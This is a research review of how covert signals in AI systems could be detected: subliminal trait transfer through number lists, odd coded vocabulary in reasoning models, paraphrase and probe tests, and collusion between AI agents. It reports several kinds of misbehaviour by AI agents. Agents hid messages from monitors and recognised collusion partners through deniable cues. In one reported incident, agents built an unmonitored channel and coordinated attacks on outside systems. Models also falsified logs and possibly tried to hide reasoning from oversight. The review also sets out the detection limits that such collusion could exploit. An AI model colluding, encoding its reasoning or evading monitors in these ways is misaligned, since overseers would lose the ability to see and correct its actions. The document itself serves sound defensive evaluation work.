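A filter for loaded numbers can fail because its list is incomplete. The list in *Homeopathic Learning* includes 18 and 88 but not 14. Adding 14 is easy, but even a complete list of human codes would miss numbers that encode "owl" for a model, because no number means "owl" to people.

Tang and colleagues tested what in the number lists carries the preference. They counted how often the teacher wrote each number in first position, then replaced every number in a fresh set of lists with a random draw that matched those frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers. Pythia students trained on the scrambled lists still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, while OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. In Pythia, at least, much of the signal is therefore in slight changes to how often each number appears. Earlier studies of chatbots had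 scrambled the numbers in related ways and found that the effect mostly disappeared.

Suppose 347 makes up 1.0% of the numbers a model normally writes, and 1.1% when the model is told to love owls. In an equal mixture of numbers from both conditions, a 347 comes from the owl-loving model with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. That is too close to even for anyone to sensibly label a single 347 as coded or innocent. Banning 347 wouldn't help much, since the frequencies of hundreds of other numbers would have shifted slightly too.

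Comparing large samples works better. To distinguish 1.0% from 1.1% by two standard errors, a tester needs about 83,000 numbers from each model, and 10,000 lists of ten numbers would supply 100,000. This is the classical method of looking for steganography, and here the developer may have the innocent sample it needs, because the same model can write lists without the suspicious instruction. But the comparison would show only that the lists differ, not whether the difference came from a preference for owls or an intent to do harm.

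### Recovering the trait as text

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that recovers the trait in words. It relies on the idea that the teacher's hidden instruction should predict the teacher's number lists better than any other instruction.

SALVE first puts a block of adjustable numbers where the model's instruction would normally go and tunes them until the model predicts the lists as well as possible, leaving the model unchanged. People can't read these numbers as text, so SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its instructions in words. The model often gives a generic answer, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, sampling many candidates and keeping those that best predict the data.

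Hu and colleagues ran this five times on lists from each of four teacher models, which had been instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles and owls respectively. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The recovered instructions improved prediction about three-quarters as much as the real ones did.

None of the seven other search methods produced an instruction that named the animal. In one, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed instructions to explain them. For the cat data, it proposed a "strict numeric puzzle solver", which is roughly what any monitor would conclude from reading the lists.

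SALVE is one of the more promising tools for this problem because it needs no list of codes, though it does need access to a suitable model's internals. The owl experiments suit it because a short instruction did produce the data. It also recovered traits from ordinary preference data that researchers had selected to encourage flattery or misalignment, including in a test across different models. Before relying on it, a tester should run it on lists from a teacher with no special trait to learn how often it reports a trait that isn't there.

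The amount of data also matters. When Dong and colleagues trained students on 1,000 lists, only two of 16 animals stood out from all the alternatives, and a student of a tiger-loving teacher might prefer lions. With 40,000 lists, 14 of the 16 stood out. A developer who trains on a small sample to check for hidden traits could therefore find nothing, or the wrong trait, and then get a very different result from the full dataset.

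### The odd words in o3's reasoning

Number lists affect a model through training, whereas a private code in a model's reasoning would be useful to it while it works on a task. The best-known candidate for such a code comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues published some of its reasoning, in which words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" recur where they make little sense. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an example and say it is unclear whether the words are harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

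Models other than o3 also produce strange reasoning. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post, points out that published reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains the same peculiar words, including "marinade". A commenter on another post, *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, listed DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 4 as further examples.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) offers a general explanation. Developers now train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. This reward doesn't require the reasoning to be in normal English, so its style and the meanings of its words can drift. The result could be a useful private vocabulary or meaningless text. If a model happens to write "marinade" several times before reaching a right answer, training rewards the whole attempt, including the repeated word.

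Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI returned to o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They examined versions of the model from different stages of training, before any safety training, and tracked how it used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early versions rarely used these words. Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking the model's work rather than to something in the task.

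Some of o3's vocabulary does carry meaning, but not the words that look strange. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read a great deal of reasoning to find "watchers" and "scoreboard", whereas "illusions" is obvious at a glance. Human codes also vary in this way, with "cosmopolitan" attracting none of the attention that "gymcel" does. A monitor that flags odd words would therefore have caught "marinade" but missed "watchers".

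"Redwood" is another example. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to other organisations, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This may not be a simple mistake, because according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. It seems to have turned a borrowed name into a general term, much as antisemites use "George Soros" to refer to more than one man. A reader who knows the field can work out what it means. None of this suggests that the models were trying to hide anything.

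### Testing whether a word means anything

A tester can start by comparing the contexts in which a word appears. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this by classifying what "watchers" referred to in each use, at each stage of training. For a word with no obvious reference, such as "marinade", the tester can compare its frequency in tasks that differ in only one feature, such as whether anyone will check the result. If the word appears equally often in all of them, and mostly in repetitive strings, it is probably filler. If it becomes ten times as common when someone will check, it may refer to checking, or it may just appear whenever a task gets difficult.

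Replacing the word can help settle that. The tester stops the model partway through its reasoning, changes the word, lets the model continue, and repeats this many times. Suppose a model has to decide whether to falsify a log, and its reasoning so far contains "watchers might look". With invented results for 200 continuations of each version:

| Version of the reasoning | Model falsifies the log |
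|---|---|
| Original, with "watchers" | 40% |
| "Watchers" replaced by "monitors" | 42% |
| "Watchers" replaced by an unrelated noun | 70% |
| Sentence deleted | 71% |

The 30-point difference between "watchers" and the unrelated noun is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. "Watchers" affects what the model does, and "monitors" has nearly the same effect, so the two words probably have similar meanings for the model.

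The unrelated noun is an important control because models react to strangeness itself. When Abram put nonsense words in the prompt instead of numbers, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned the dinner party in about 40% of its replies and wrote nonsense of its own. A change in behaviour after an odd substitution may therefore not come from the lost meaning. A tester can also miss a meaning that does affect behaviour. If the reasoning mentions the watchers five times, changing one mention may do nothing, so the tester should change them all.

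*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines reasoning as encoded if both deleting it and rewording it make the model's answers worse, because the model depends on conventions beyond the normal meaning of the words. If deleting the reasoning has no effect, the model may have settled on its answer beforehand and written the reasoning to justify it. By this definition, "marinade" would count as encoded only if the model did worse without it.

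### Paraphrase and retrain

Rewording can also test a whole body of reasoning, with no suspicious word to start from. Fabien Roger of Anthropic proposed a check of this kind in 2025. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the tester:

1. collects reasoning from a model that has been through reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that might have produced a code;
2. has another model paraphrase it;
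3. trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another on the paraphrases;
4. compares how well the two copies perform.

If a model's reasoning contains a useful code that depends on exact wording, a copy trained on paraphrases of that reasoning should do worse than a copy trained on the original. Roger ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no sign of encoded reasoning.

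Anwar and colleagues, and Roger, point out that both results are hard to interpret. If the two copies do equally well, the code may have survived the paraphrase, or the base model may never have learned to use it from the examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have dropped a legitimate step in the argument or written prose that is harder to learn from. Anwar and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that some codes survive paraphrase.

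Two controls would make the check more convincing. A tester could run it on a model with a known code, such as the one that writes "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. If the check misses that code, its failure to find one in Claude is weak evidence that Claude has none. The tester could also run it on reasoning from a model with no code, to measure how much paraphrasing alone lowers performance. If performance drops by three points for that model and four for the suspect model, a code could explain only one point of the drop.

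Anwar and colleagues write that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to have publicly reported a test meant to rule out encoded reasoning. The test appears in one of its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes a related finding from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context. A monitor that can read the languages would understand them, so they are closer to a public code than to a private one, but a human reviewer who reads only English would be unable to follow the reasoning.

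### Does a dog whistle survive paraphrase?

Whether paraphrasing an output removes a covert meaning depends on what carries that meaning. "Wonder-working power" comes from a hymn, and "impressive strength" would not carry the religious meaning for an evangelical listener. Rewriting 88 as "eighty-eight" might not be enough to remove the code, but rewriting it as "nearly ninety" would. Replacing "inner city" with "downtown neighborhoods" in a politician's complaint removes some of the racial meaning, as McCready's objection to Khoo implies, but some may remain because the sentence still describes people on welfare in a way that fits the stereotype.

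Among covert signals, a slant survives paraphrasing best. Farquhar and colleagues' loan summaries conveyed nationality through tone, which a faithful paraphraser preserves, so a harsh summary stays harsh when it is reworded.

Paraphrasers also differ in whether they detect coded meanings. One that misses the code may paraphrase Grok's remark about the surname as "it happens every time", which keeps the insinuation. If it detects the code, it may instead write "people with Jewish names are always behind this", which is more offensive but much more useful to a monitor because it states the meaning openly.

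Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do something similar. They reasoned that paraphrasing can shrink the steganographic gap either by destroying the code, so that the Receiver loses its advantage, or by translating it, so that the Sentinel benefits too. They rewarded a small model for rewriting the Sun, Moon, East and West reasoning to shrink the gap, and penalised it if the Receiver's answer changed. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the Sentinel. A paraphraser trained without the reward for shrinking the gap did not have this effect.

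A developer can stop a message by destroying its code, as the wartime censor did by changing "dead" to "deceased". Translating the code also reveals the message. But training the translator required a Receiver that could already read the code and a task with known answers, so the translator is most useful once a tester has found a code and wants to know what it means.

Paraphrasing offers little protection against subliminal learning through numbers, because numbers have no synonyms. Tang and colleagues' scrambled lists show that even redrawing every number at random can preserve much of the signal if the frequencies stay the same.

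### Reading internal activity

If a model's words can't be trusted, a tester can look at the numerical activity inside the model as it processes them. Researchers try to find patterns in this activity that correspond to particular concepts. If they find one, they can check whether it is active when the model writes an innocent-looking word.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a "toxic persona" pattern that mediates broader misbehaviour in models trained on deliberately incorrect machine-written answers. A monitor could watch for this pattern without reading the output. However, the pattern was not very active in models trained on human-written data, although some of those models also scored as misaligned. Many of their answers were incoherent, so they may have had a different problem, and not flagging them may be correct. Either way, a monitor tuned to one pattern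 covers only the kind of failure that produced that pattern.

Internal measurements don't always add much to simpler ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the owl effect to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that produces a trait when researchers add it. Tang and colleagues extracted such vectors from their teachers and found that the vectors that worked best on students tended to come from the teachers that passed on their preferences most strongly. But after they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal, which they could measure from its answers, the vectors predicted nothing further. Rao and colleagues likewise found that internal signs reported in earlier work did not consistently track misaligned behaviour.

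These tools could still help test a specific suspicious word. A tester could compare a model's internal activity at "watchers" with its activity at "monitors", "birdwatchers" and a few dozen other words. If the activity at "watchers" resembles the activity at "monitors" only in tasks where someone might be checking, that would support the result of the replacement test, and the tester wouldn't have to alter the text.

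Dog whistles would be a good way to calibrate such a tool, because the tester already has labelled coded and innocent uses of "cosmopolitan" in identical wording and can check whether the activity differs between them. If the tool can't separate them in a model that can explain the code when asked, there is little reason to trust its results for "marinade". Success would prove less than failure, as with any test on a public code.

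Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against its written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. In a test about falsifying logs, o3's reasoning mentioned oversight or rewards in 54.9% of samples late in its capabilities training but in only 2.7% by the time OpenAI released it, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't tell whether safety training gave the model better reasons for behaving well or taught it to stop writing about being watched.

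## Testing for coded collusion between AI agents

When a model writes coded reasoning for its own use, training shapes the writer and the reader together, but separate agents must agree on a code or already share one. They may not know which other agents would cooperate, and honest agents on the same channel can read every message and report it. An evaluation therefore has to measure whether agents can coordinate on a code, whether they are inclined to, and how likely an overseer is to notice.

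Motwani and colleagues use a simple model to explain why agents might collude secretly even if nobody intended it. An agent's score has one part for reaching its goal and another for obeying the rules. Suppose that an honest trading agent scores 10, that colluding raises this to 14, and that getting caught subtracts 6. Open collusion then scores 8 and undetected collusion 14, so training that rewards the total favours secrecy. If an overseer catches a share *q* of secret collusion, its average score is 14 − 6*q*, which is higher than the score for honest trading unless *q* is at least two-thirds.

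Agents also don't need a code if they have a channel that nobody reads. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a security incident at OpenAI in which agents used a flaw in a package manager to build such a channel and coordinated attacks on outside systems through it. A monitor of the official channel could not have read those messages.

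### CASE and later tests of ability

In 2024 Motwani and colleagues introduced CASE, short for Collusion and Steganographic Evaluation. It tests the skills behind steganography separately, since a model that lacks one of them can't use a method that depends on it:

| Method | Monitor it is meant to defeat | What the agents must share besides the code | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an existing text | One that overlooks the changes | Nothing | None of those below |
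| Relying on limits to computing power | One that can't do enough computation | Sampling settings and keys | Sampling its own outputs, encryption |
| Relying on information theory | Any monitor | Sampling settings and a key for one use only | Sampling its own outputs, estimating their probabilities, storing the key, fitting the message to those probabilities |

Agents that can't discuss a code in advance also have to arrive at the same one independently. CASE tests a simple form of this by checking whether models can identify a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to everyone, like noon as a time to meet.

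GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, although Motwani and colleagues still called the models' steganographic abilities limited. They found that these abilities grew with general capability, and that equally capable overseers could not keep up. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results are mainly useful as a baseline.

Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, trained some models to develop codes, asked other models to hide messages, and checked whether models would hide messages without being asked in situations that encouraged it. The models' abilities were still rudimentary, but improved markedly when the researchers told them which method to use. A tester who gives no guidance may therefore underestimate what a model could do with help from a user or another agent.

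Most tests of whether agents can pass hidden messages count how often the receiver recovers the whole message, so they don't show whether the sender or the receiver failed. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) scores the two agents separately, using a program to check whether the message is in the text. Suppose a sender hides the message correctly in 80 of 100 texts and the receiver recovers it from 40. The usual score is 40%, but a better receiver could raise it to 80% without any change in the sender.

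### Finding a partner in public

A dog whistle can show the in-group what kind of person the speaker is, as "big pharma" does for people who distrust vaccines. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can recognise each other in a similar way. Three, five or seven agents discussed a payment system for an invented company in a public work channel. Two were "schemers" whose goal was to find each other, but neither knew how many of the other agents, if any, shared their role. The rest had instructions to do their work and flag suspicious behaviour. Each schemer could privately name one suspected partner, and a trial succeeded if the two named each other within 15 rounds.

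In some trials the schemers also received advice to use deniable remarks that suited the task. Each combination had 30 trials, and the numbers that succeeded were:

| Agents in the channel | Schemers had advice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 21 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | No | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 7 | No | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
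| 3 | Yes | 28 | 27 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 5 | Yes | 17 | 25 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | Yes | 18 | 18 | 1 | 0.8 |

Gemini succeeded in 45 of 90 trials without advice. Its schemers worked distinctive cues into the engineering discussion and treated a colleague that picked one up as a likely partner. Claude often avoided signalling because it might be detected, but with advice it did about as well as Gemini. Both conditions were needed because the trials with advice revealed Claude's ability to signal but exaggerated its inclination to do so. Gemini had been given the goal of finding a partner, so its results don't show that agents would look for one unasked.

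None of the ordinary agents flagged a colluding agent. Kaushik and colleagues also had separate monitors score the public messages, in 36 combinations of monitor and type of trial. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary agents by mistake, the monitor caught fewer than half of the successful pairs in 31 of the 36 combinations. The monitors caught between 17% and 45% of Gemini's pairs without advice. A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high where collusion is rare.

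In Kaushik and colleagues' account, a message in a given situation provides evidence of strength *E*. The partner acts if *E* reaches a threshold θ<sub>C</sub>, and the monitor acts if it reaches θ<sub>D</sub>. A deniable signal works when:

θ<sub>C</sub> ≤ *E* < θ<sub>D</sub>

In a second set of experiments, where the agents already knew their partners, making messages vaguer could reduce detection faster than it reduced coordination.

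The thresholds may differ partly because the readers start with different expectations. Suppose a schemer thinks it 50% likely that a colleague is a partner, and that partners pick up a cue 60% of the time and ordinary colleagues 20%. If the colleague picks up one cue, the schemer's estimate rises to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. A monitor that starts from 1% and sees the same two messages reaches only about 8%. It could understand the exchange as well as the schemer does and still be right not to raise an alarm.

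### Auditing what the group does

If messages give too little evidence, an overseer can look at the agents' choices. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, used tasks such as assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients, where a program can calculate how good each combination of choices is. An agent's regret is how much more it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The measure of collusion is:

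coalition advantage = other agents' average regret − coalition's average regret

If the coalition's average regret is 0.1 and the other agents' average is 0.3, the coalition advantage is 0.2. A language model also reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of groups that had only a public channel. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, while the judge's score rose by a point or more for only two. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each of these increases occurred in 15 of the 19 models.

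The paper concludes that most models are prone to collude when given a secret channel, but the evidence is weak, since the advantage rose for only 11 of 19 models. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance for about half the models, and it would rise for 11 or more about a third of the time. In one published example of "unprompted collusion," an agent tells the other which task it will take so that they don't duplicate work, which seems more like ordinary cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra chance to talk. A control group with an extra channel that everyone could read would help separate them.

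Comparing messages with choices is more useful. Some agents planned to collude but mostly made honest choices, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". A monitor that read only their messages would overestimate the damage, and one that checked only their choices would miss a plan that might work next time. Opportunity also mattered, as coalitions in the hospital task achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent in charge of shared resources.

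Outside a test, an auditor may not be able to calculate the best choices, or know which agents to treat as the coalition.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Rose and colleagues trained probes to detect collusion and created a benchmark, NARCBench, to test them. In its main task, four agents discuss a question and vote. In half of the runs, some of the agents first agree in a private channel to push for a particular option. The researchers trained the probes on this task and then tested them on others without retraining.

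Many of the results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen collusive run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Committees on subjects left out of the training | AUROC 1.00 |
| Blackjack, with one agent signalling the card count in its table talk | AUROC 0.99–1.00 with the best method for each model |
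| Six new kinds of task, including code sabotage and stock manipulation | Best method caught 38% of collusive runs with 1% false alarms |
| Agents approving work they couldn't check, with no instruction to collude | AUROC 0.49–0.73, depending on the method |

The blackjack result is impressive because the agents invented a new code for each of 20 games. Language models reading the table talk couldn't tell collusive games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of that kind of code. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the committees instead, caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. But there were only 20 honest games for comparison, and a detector with no false alarms in 20 games could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

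The last row of the table is the closest to collusion that arises by itself, and three of the five methods did no better than chance on it. It is also unclear what the methods should have found, because agents reasoned about collusion in their justifications and reflections in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. Rose and colleagues can't say whether agents in the other rounds colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

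### Told to collude or decided to collude

In NARCBench's committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, just as a dog whistle detector can do well by matching words if the innocent posts never contain the coded term.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added the missing comparison by giving some agents the instruction to collude along with a sentence saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained by NARCBench's method couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe that had seen refusers in training separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the model's input. In repeats with two other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75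 and 0.80. The instruction therefore accounted for most but not all of the probe's success.

The timing of a test can also inflate its result. A rule that checked only whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it could detect nothing before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the same instruction and letting each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers with the instruction removed (AUROC 0.73), so the agents' internal activity seems to contain some information about the decision. Used as an alarm, the best version caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. A probe that mainly detects instructions can still be useful if an attacker has hidden an instruction in an agent's input where the monitor can't see it.

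Mohsin and Rahman also found that in 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. This is less of a problem for text monitors than it sounds, because in many of these attempts the colluders had probably given up on the plan. Based on their other figures, all the colluders voted for the target in only about 14% of these attempts, compared with 78% of the rest.

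A classifier built from labels of which option each agent supported in each round was meant to find the limit of what any text monitor could detect. It caught only 5% of collusion attempts, with 1% false alarms. A simple classifier based on word counts caught 20%, and a language model reading the conversation caught 25%. The public messages must therefore contain evidence beyond which side each agent took, and the real limit is higher than 5%.

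### What an outside monitor can see

Probes need access to the internals of every agent, which no one has when the agents belong to competing companies. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) designed a detector for this case that uses only messages, tool calls and timing. The planned tasks are procurement auctions, peer review and code review, with colluders that keep changing their covert code to avoid detection. Ghanem states that the numbers in the results tables are placeholders, so the paper provides no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

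It does set out a limit on any such detector. If TV is again the total variation distance, this time between honest and collusive behaviour, then:

recall ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

With 1% false alarms and a TV of 0.05, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. Combining sessions can raise this limit. Under the bound Ghanem uses, a statistical difference of 0.005 in one session limits TV to √(0.005/2) = 0.05. Over 100 independent sessions, the differences add up to 0.5 and the bound rises to √(0.5/2) = 0.5. An overseer who can link an agent's sessions might therefore detect a code that is invisible in any single session.

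In Ghanem's tasks, colluding agents typically need to send only one to three bits per round, such as which company should win the auction. A dog whistle carries about as much information, so its low capacity does little to limit its use as a model for collusion.

### Coordinating through true statements

A monitor that checks whether each statement is true and harmless can miss collusion that depends on which statements the agents choose. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), colluding agents select and order true fragments so that other agents reach a false conclusion. The misled agents then pass the conclusion on, rather like the reporters who replayed the Horton advertisement.

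This resembles Khoo's account of code words, because the reader supplies the false part. But the colluders plan together explicitly and aim the true statements at their victims, so the statements are not a code between partners. Kaushik and colleagues' experiment is closer to a dog whistle, because the remarks make sense as ordinary engineering talk but the partner recognises something more in them.

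Ghanem considers messages hidden in the choice of true statements the hardest to detect, because they leave few traces in wording or timing. A tester can compare the suspect agent's choices with those of an honest agent that has the same facts. For example, the honest agent might mention a supplier's late deliveries in 50 of 100 reports, while the suspect mentions them in 95 of 100 when a particular buyer is reading and in 50 of 100 otherwise. Every report may be accurate, but the buyer could be learning something from the choice of facts.

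Labelling rules can exclude coded collusion. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counts a message as tacit collusion only if a reasonable competitor would take it as an invitation to coordinate, and it excludes vague complaints about costs. This rule protects honest sellers, but a careful colluder would choose that kind of complaint. When the competitors are language models, a tester can test whether a complaint works as an invitation by giving it to one of them and seeing whether it raises its prices.

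### When the monitor shares the agent's associations

Artem Karpov conjectures that an agent and its monitor could share associations that a human auditor lacks. If a harmless phrase often appeared near harmful material in their training data, the agent might use it as a signal. The monitor might recognise the signal and deliberately lower its suspicion, while the auditor would see nothing odd.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Subliminal learning shows that related models can respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, but that effect comes from training on the patterns, while the monitor would have to respond to a phrase just by reading it.

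Kaushik and colleagues' results contain a small hint that a monitor may be lenient towards agents running on its own model. When monitors read the whole conversation afterwards, a Gemini monitor caught about 10 of the Gemini agents' 45 successful pairs without advice (22%), and a Claude monitor caught about 17 (38%). The Gemini monitor wasn't simply worse, since it did slightly better on pairs with advice (82% against 78%). But with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The Gemini monitor might also have failed to recognise the signal because Gemini's habits of speech seemed normal to it, rather than because it was lenient.

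An experiment would need to separate recognition from leniency. Testers could give the same conversations to a monitor from the agents' own model family, a monitor from another family and a human auditor. In one condition they would say that two agents are signalling and ask which two. In the other they would ask each reader only to monitor the conversation as usual. If Karpov is right, the results should look like this:

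| Reader | Identifies the pair when told there is one | Raises an alarm in normal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor from the same family | Often | Seldom |
| Monitor from another family | Less often | Seldom |
| Human auditor | Seldom | Seldom |

If the monitor from the same family couldn't identify the pair either, it would have missed the signal. If it could, it might still not have reported the pair because the evidence was weak. To check this, the testers could replace the phrase with an invented codeword and teach the monitor what it means, so that the evidence is about equally strong. If the monitor reported the codeword but not the original phrase, that would be good evidence for the conjecture. Repeating the experiment with Claude agents would show whether the Claude monitor then became the lenient one.

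### Which dog-whistle methods carry over

Word lists are a poor defence against agents that can invent a new code for every game of blackjack, but searching for words can still catch agents that don't use a code. In episodes of unprompted collusion released by Shi and colleagues, the agents discussed the collusion openly, so a classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89, while Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance. Rose and colleagues found open reasoning in only 2 of 229 rounds, but they used their own runs and checked only the justifications and reflections. A word search takes little compute, so it is worth running first.

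Comparing communities looks more promising. De Kock's method finds words that link particular groups of users, and a tester could similarly look for pairs of agents that keep picking up each other's unusual terms. Ghanem proposes a related check, shuffling the agents' identities to see whether the link between what particular agents write and who wins disappears. Honest agents working on the same part of a task will also echo each other, so the tester needs honest runs of that task for comparison, which are easy to generate. There are no published results yet for either check on colluding agents.

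Comparing readers also suits this problem because the two agents are separate readers. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap could measure how much better a schemer identifies its partner from the conversation than a Sentinel does. The schemers in Kaushik and colleagues' game knew that a partner might exist and the other agents did not, so a fair test would give the Sentinel that information too. If the Sentinel then identified the pair as often as the schemers identified each other, the signal would not be covert to that Sentinel. The developer would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm.
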